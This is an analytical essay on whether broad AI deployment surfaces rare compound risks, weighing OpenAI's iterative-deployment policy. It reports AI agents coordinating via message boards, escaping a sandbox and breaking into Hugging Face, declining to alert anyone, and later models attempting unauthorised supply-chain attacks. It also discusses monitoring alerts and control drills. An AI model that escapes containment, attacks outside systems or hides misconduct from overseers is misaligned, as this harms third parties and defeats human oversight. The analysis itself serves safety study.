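OpenAI based its new evaluation on one result of the incident, as it had done after the earlier failures of its long-task model. A test of the combined factors should also include messages from other agents, since the earlier message boards had a large influence. Testers could place agents in a sealed simulation, give some of them solvable tasks and others impossible ones, and vary whether they can communicate. The tasks and shared service should differ from those in the incident. Otherwise, a model might pass because it has learned to avoid Artifactory or ExploitGym's impossible tasks, and still behave the same way elsewhere.

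Testers could also check whether agents behave better when they have an easy way to report a problem. METR searched all its trajectories and found only three to six cases in which agents considered alerting a person about the misconduct, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. A button for reporting an impossible task might give an agent a reason to stop, and comparing runs with and without the button would show whether it works.

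The company's response also needs testing. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but its incident report gives no test results for this. The later replay of records from the attack is consistent with that timing, but it tested the system only on a known failure and cannot show what people would have done after receiving the alert. On 27 June, staff received an alert, found the message board and let the evaluation continue.

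Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. To test the rule in unannounced drills, the company could simulate an incident, send warnings like those of 26 May and 27 June to different teams among ordinary alerts, and record whether anyone connects them and stops the run.

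## Whether broad use brings rare interactions to light

A popular AI system soon encounters more situations than any group of testers could create. Its users bring their own files, tools, habits and mistakes, so even a combination that occurs once in 100 million sessions will eventually appear. The argument for broad use is that somebody will then notice the harm, and the developer can fix the cause while its models are still too weak to do lasting damage. On this view, holding the system back would only delay the discovery until a more capable model encountered the same combination.

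*AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from the European think tank CFG, reports Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's remark that developers discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it to a million users. By the rule of three, a problem that affects about 1 person in 330,000 has a 95% chance of affecting at least one of a million users, a group larger than any red team. CFG adds that testers don't know how many capabilities they have yet to find.

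CFG's example is ChatGPT's odd behaviour with certain words. When asked to repeat "TheNitromeFan", it answered "128". This became known after millions of people had started using ChatGPT, but CFG credits two researchers with working it out. Researchers also found EchoLeak and the flaws on Willison's list. In these cases, release helped because it let outsiders examine the product. A developer could give outside researchers access without releasing the product to everyone.

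The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, agrees that no tester can draw out a model's capabilities as fully as the internet will. He concludes that developers should be more cautious before release, setting their safety thresholds low enough to allow for what their tests have missed.

### How OpenAI's position changed

OpenAI calls its version of the argument iterative deployment. The company releases a system, learns from its use and applies the lessons to the next one. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* defended this partly by arguing that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was very difficult to plan without real experience. It also argued that releasing weaker systems first would let society learn while the stakes were relatively low and avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI added that the dangers of deployment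 might one day outweigh the benefits, in which case it would significantly change its plans.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) said that laboratory work could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse the company's technology. OpenAI would therefore release each system to "a steadily broadening group of people" and base its safeguards on the misuse it observed.

By early 2025, OpenAI had linked the policy to a theory of how AI progresses. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company used to expect a sudden jump to AI as capable as people. Developers would learn little about such a jump from weak systems, so the safe course was to treat even those with great caution, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, and developers could learn from each one how to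 make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release tools that the model had made but not the model itself.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that this post subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Nobody could meet that standard for a very rare compound risk, because a few thousand tests would almost certainly miss it. Learning from use also suits OpenAI's commercial strategy, as The Decoder notes in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. That is a reason to want evidence from outside the company, though it doesn't make the theory wrong.

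In 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* did not allow the company to deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. At the higher Critical level, the framework also required safeguards during development, even for a model the company did not plan to release.

In 2026, OpenAI gave much more weight to what happens before release. In July, it cited its long-task model as a success for iterative deployment, but it had learned from a small group of employees whose access it could pause. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that developing and testing models internally also becomes riskier as they improve. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company paused reinforcement learning (a kind of training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

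OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then announced that the company had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release, and would at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. By 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was calling for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In 2023, the company had mainly wanted evidence from use to improve its next system, but it now also wanted evidence of safety before continuing to train the current one.

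Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy. But he still holds the original argument. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report on his appearance at the DealBook Summit on 18 November, he called the incidents with OpenAI's agents lessons and said confronting reality was the only known way to make the technology safe.

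OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the same day, describes sandboxes for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use; and protection against misuse and misaligned behaviour for public use. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that, at the end of the month, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold.

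Altman's remark fits these policies if "reality" includes closely watched use by a few people. Limited release is safer than broad release, but it produces too few sessions to reliably reveal the rare interactions that only broad release was supposed to find. The 200-user trial described earlier, with 120,000 sessions, would have only a 0.12% chance of including an event that occurs once in 100 million sessions.

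### From an event to a fix

Broad use makes a system safer only if a harmful combination of capabilities occurs, someone notices the harm, someone reports it, someone identifies the cause, and a fix is in place before the combination does serious harm. Adding users mainly makes the combination more likely to occur.

If a harmful interaction occurs in 1 of 100 million sessions and people use the system for a billion sessions a week, the harm occurs ten times a week. If people notice and report 1% of these events, the developer receives one report every ten weeks. If investigators trace a tenth of the reports to the right cause, they identify the cause about once every 100 weeks, or once per 1,000 harmful events.

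| Events reported | Reports correctly traced | Average number of events before someone finds the cause | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 100 weeks |
| 1% | 50% | 200 | 20 weeks |
| 20% | 10% | 50 | 5 weeks |
| 20% | 50% | 10 | 1 week |

The number of users does not affect the third column. With ten times as many users, investigators would find the cause in about 10 weeks instead of 100, but the system would still have caused harm about 1,000 times by then. Better reporting and better investigation reduce the number of people harmed.

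These are averages, and finding the cause may take much longer. There is a 37% chance that nobody will have found it after 100 weeks, and a 5% chance that nobody will have found it after 300 weeks and 3,000 events. The calculation also treats each report separately. If investigators instead need ten similar reports to recognise a pattern, they again have to wait for about 1,000 events.

The fix also has to come before a far graver event happens. Each event in the example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading investigators to the cause. If 1 event in 1,000 is grave, investigators have an even chance of finding the cause before the first grave event. If 1 in 100 is grave, their chance falls to about 9%.

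Harm from compound risks is likely to be hard to notice, report and trace to its cause. A user whose agent has sent her files to a thief may see only the summary she asked for. If she does notice the theft, she may not know which company to tell, and each company may find that its own product worked as intended.

Monitoring can partly replace users' reports, but it costs money and staff time. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. In this example, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless session in a million would still raise 1,000 false alarms a week, compared with at most ten real ones.

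A company with extensive records may still not know how often its systems have caused harm. *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, from the Greek outlet Dnews, reports that by early October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed break-ins or damage by agents built on its platform at more than 100 organisations. The company was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data to establish the full extent.

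A developer can sometimes fix a problem without finding its exact cause. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days because complaints had started with the update, although it had not established which changes had combined to cause the problem. Withdrawing an update works well for harms that begin suddenly with its release, but it doesn't help with a harm that has occurred ten times a week for years. A developer that never learns the cause may also reintroduce the same combination later.

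A fix for one interaction may also fail to cover others. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models without their cyber safeguards would attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But in AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised supply chain attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had apparently made one known combination of skill and disobedience much safer, but a different one had become worse.

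### When the first event cannot be undone

Learning from mistakes works only if people can recover from them. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi rejects OpenAI's assumption that progress will be gradual enough to learn this way. He expects sudden changes in which old safeguards stop working just as failures become more dangerous, because greater capability can cause both. If he is right, developers who wait until they see serious harm would respond too late.

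He still considers iterative deployment helpful for current models, provided developers take proper precautions and use it partly "to figure out when to stop". He also thinks developers can safely go faster with models they keep under their control than with openly released ones, because they have more options if something goes wrong.

Limited access and rollback are part of the best response to failures discovered after deployment. They reduce the number of people exposed to a new failure and make it easier to prevent it from happening again, but they cannot undo the original failure if, for example, the model has already published a dangerous method.

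Another reply is that waiting is also risky. If a dangerous interaction already exists in today's models, it may be better to discover it now than when a later model can do more damage with it. This is probably the best argument for broad use, and it applies well to weaknesses that last from one model to the next. The data theft that Willison describes has affected products since 2023, and developers could learn about it from early cases before agents could do as much as they can today.

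The reply is much weaker when a new model supplies the missing component. Earlier OpenAI models gave up before they found a flaw in the sandbox, so they did not post the NanoGPT result publicly. More years of using those models would not have produced the incident. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

### Slow harms, short-lived models and quiet records

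Some harms develop too slowly for users to connect them with an AI system. In Carlucci and colleagues' example, checks weaken over several months, so there is no single event for anyone to report. Other harms are private. Someone who makes a bad decision after weeks of flattery from a model may not blame the model, and if she does, she may not want to discuss the decision.

A large user base also lets developers compare groups. If a developer gives a new feature to a random half of its million users, a difference between the two halves after six months may reveal a harm that no individual could recognise. But the developer has to follow people for long enough and measure the right thing. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update also compared groups, but its measures of satisfaction favoured the harmful version.

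Models may also change before enough evidence accumulates. OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as having High cyber capability in February 2026, and by 1 September it had judged GPT-6 Astra to be Critical. That interval is less than a third of the 100 weeks in the example. If a developer replaced its model every 15 weeks, each model would cause about 150 harmful events, and there would be only a 14% chance that anyone would trace the cause while that model was still in use.

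Earlier evidence can still be useful after a new model is released. If the danger comes mainly from a set of permissions, it can outlast many models, and evidence about it keeps accumulating. Developers can also turn an old incident into a test and run it on every new model. They have more reason to worry about an interaction that depends on one model's specific behavior, because a new model might remove it, strengthen it or combine it with something new.

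A long period without reports may be only weak evidence of safety. In the example, about 130 harmful events would occur in 13 billion sessions over 13 weeks, but the developer would have a 27% chance of receiving no reports. If it then applied the rule of three, it would conclude that the harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 4.3 billion sessions, when the true rate is 43 times that limit. If the developer knew that people report only 1% of events, it could correct the limit to 1 in 43 million, which is above the true rate.

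California's lawsuit, which alleges 80 incidents, raises a similar concern about OpenAI's record. The best reply is that developers can improve reporting and measure how much it misses, for example by planting failures in their records or inviting outsiders to look for gaps. ITPro reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce, another research organisation, will look for what is missing from the company's alignment tests. Their findings could make a record with few incidents more convincing if they can publish them.

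### People who did not accept the risk

Broad release also exposes people to risks they haven't agreed to take. In October 2026, Sam Altman argued that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He would not give up those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse, because he expects people to do far more good than harm with AI. But he did not think the world should accept the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control.

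People who knowingly join a trial can accept risks to themselves, but not on behalf of others an agent might affect. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops, but the organisations its agents broke into do not seem to have had one.

Altman could reply that withholding a system can also harm people. If a model would help doctors find treatments, delaying it could harm patients who never agreed to the delay. This is a serious reason not to demand zero risk, but a weaker reason to release a system before making its dangerous interactions less likely, especially when the people who get hurt are not the ones who benefit. A developer can reduce this unfairness by starting with informed volunteers, keeping agents away from outsiders' systems and compensating anyone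 who is harmed.

### Where the argument holds

Broad use is a good way to find compound risks that are frequent, visible, attributable and reversible. Whether a risk is frequent enough depends on the number of users. An event that occurs in 1 of 100 million sessions happens about ten times a week in a product with a billion weekly sessions, but might never happen in a small one. The table applies the four conditions to some of the risks discussed.

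| Risk | Frequent? | Visible? | Attributable? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two document tools that corrupt each other's formatting | Yes | Yes | Yes, if someone checks which tools were on | Usually |
| The flattering GPT-4o update | Yes | Often | To the update, but not to particular changes | The update was, but users' decisions may not be |
| Data theft such as EchoLeak | Not without an attacker | Rarely to the victim | Yes, with good records | No |
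| Harmless-looking answers that someone combines to cause biological harm | Rarely | Probably not until late | Difficult across accounts or companies | No |

The argument works well for the formatting problem and fairly well for the GPT-4o update, although some users may have suffered lasting harm before OpenAI withdrew the update. It fails for data theft and biological harm. More ordinary use would do little to reveal data theft, because an attacker has to create the conditions for it and has strong reasons to hide the result. It also fails for biological harm because even a single event could be intolerable.

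Experience can still help prevent irreversible harms if they have milder, more frequent precursors. The message boards that OpenAI's agents created before the Hugging Face break-in were such precursors. A developer that counts these near misses can learn from them before the full combination occurs. This requires investigating events in which nobody was hurt, which users have little reason to report.
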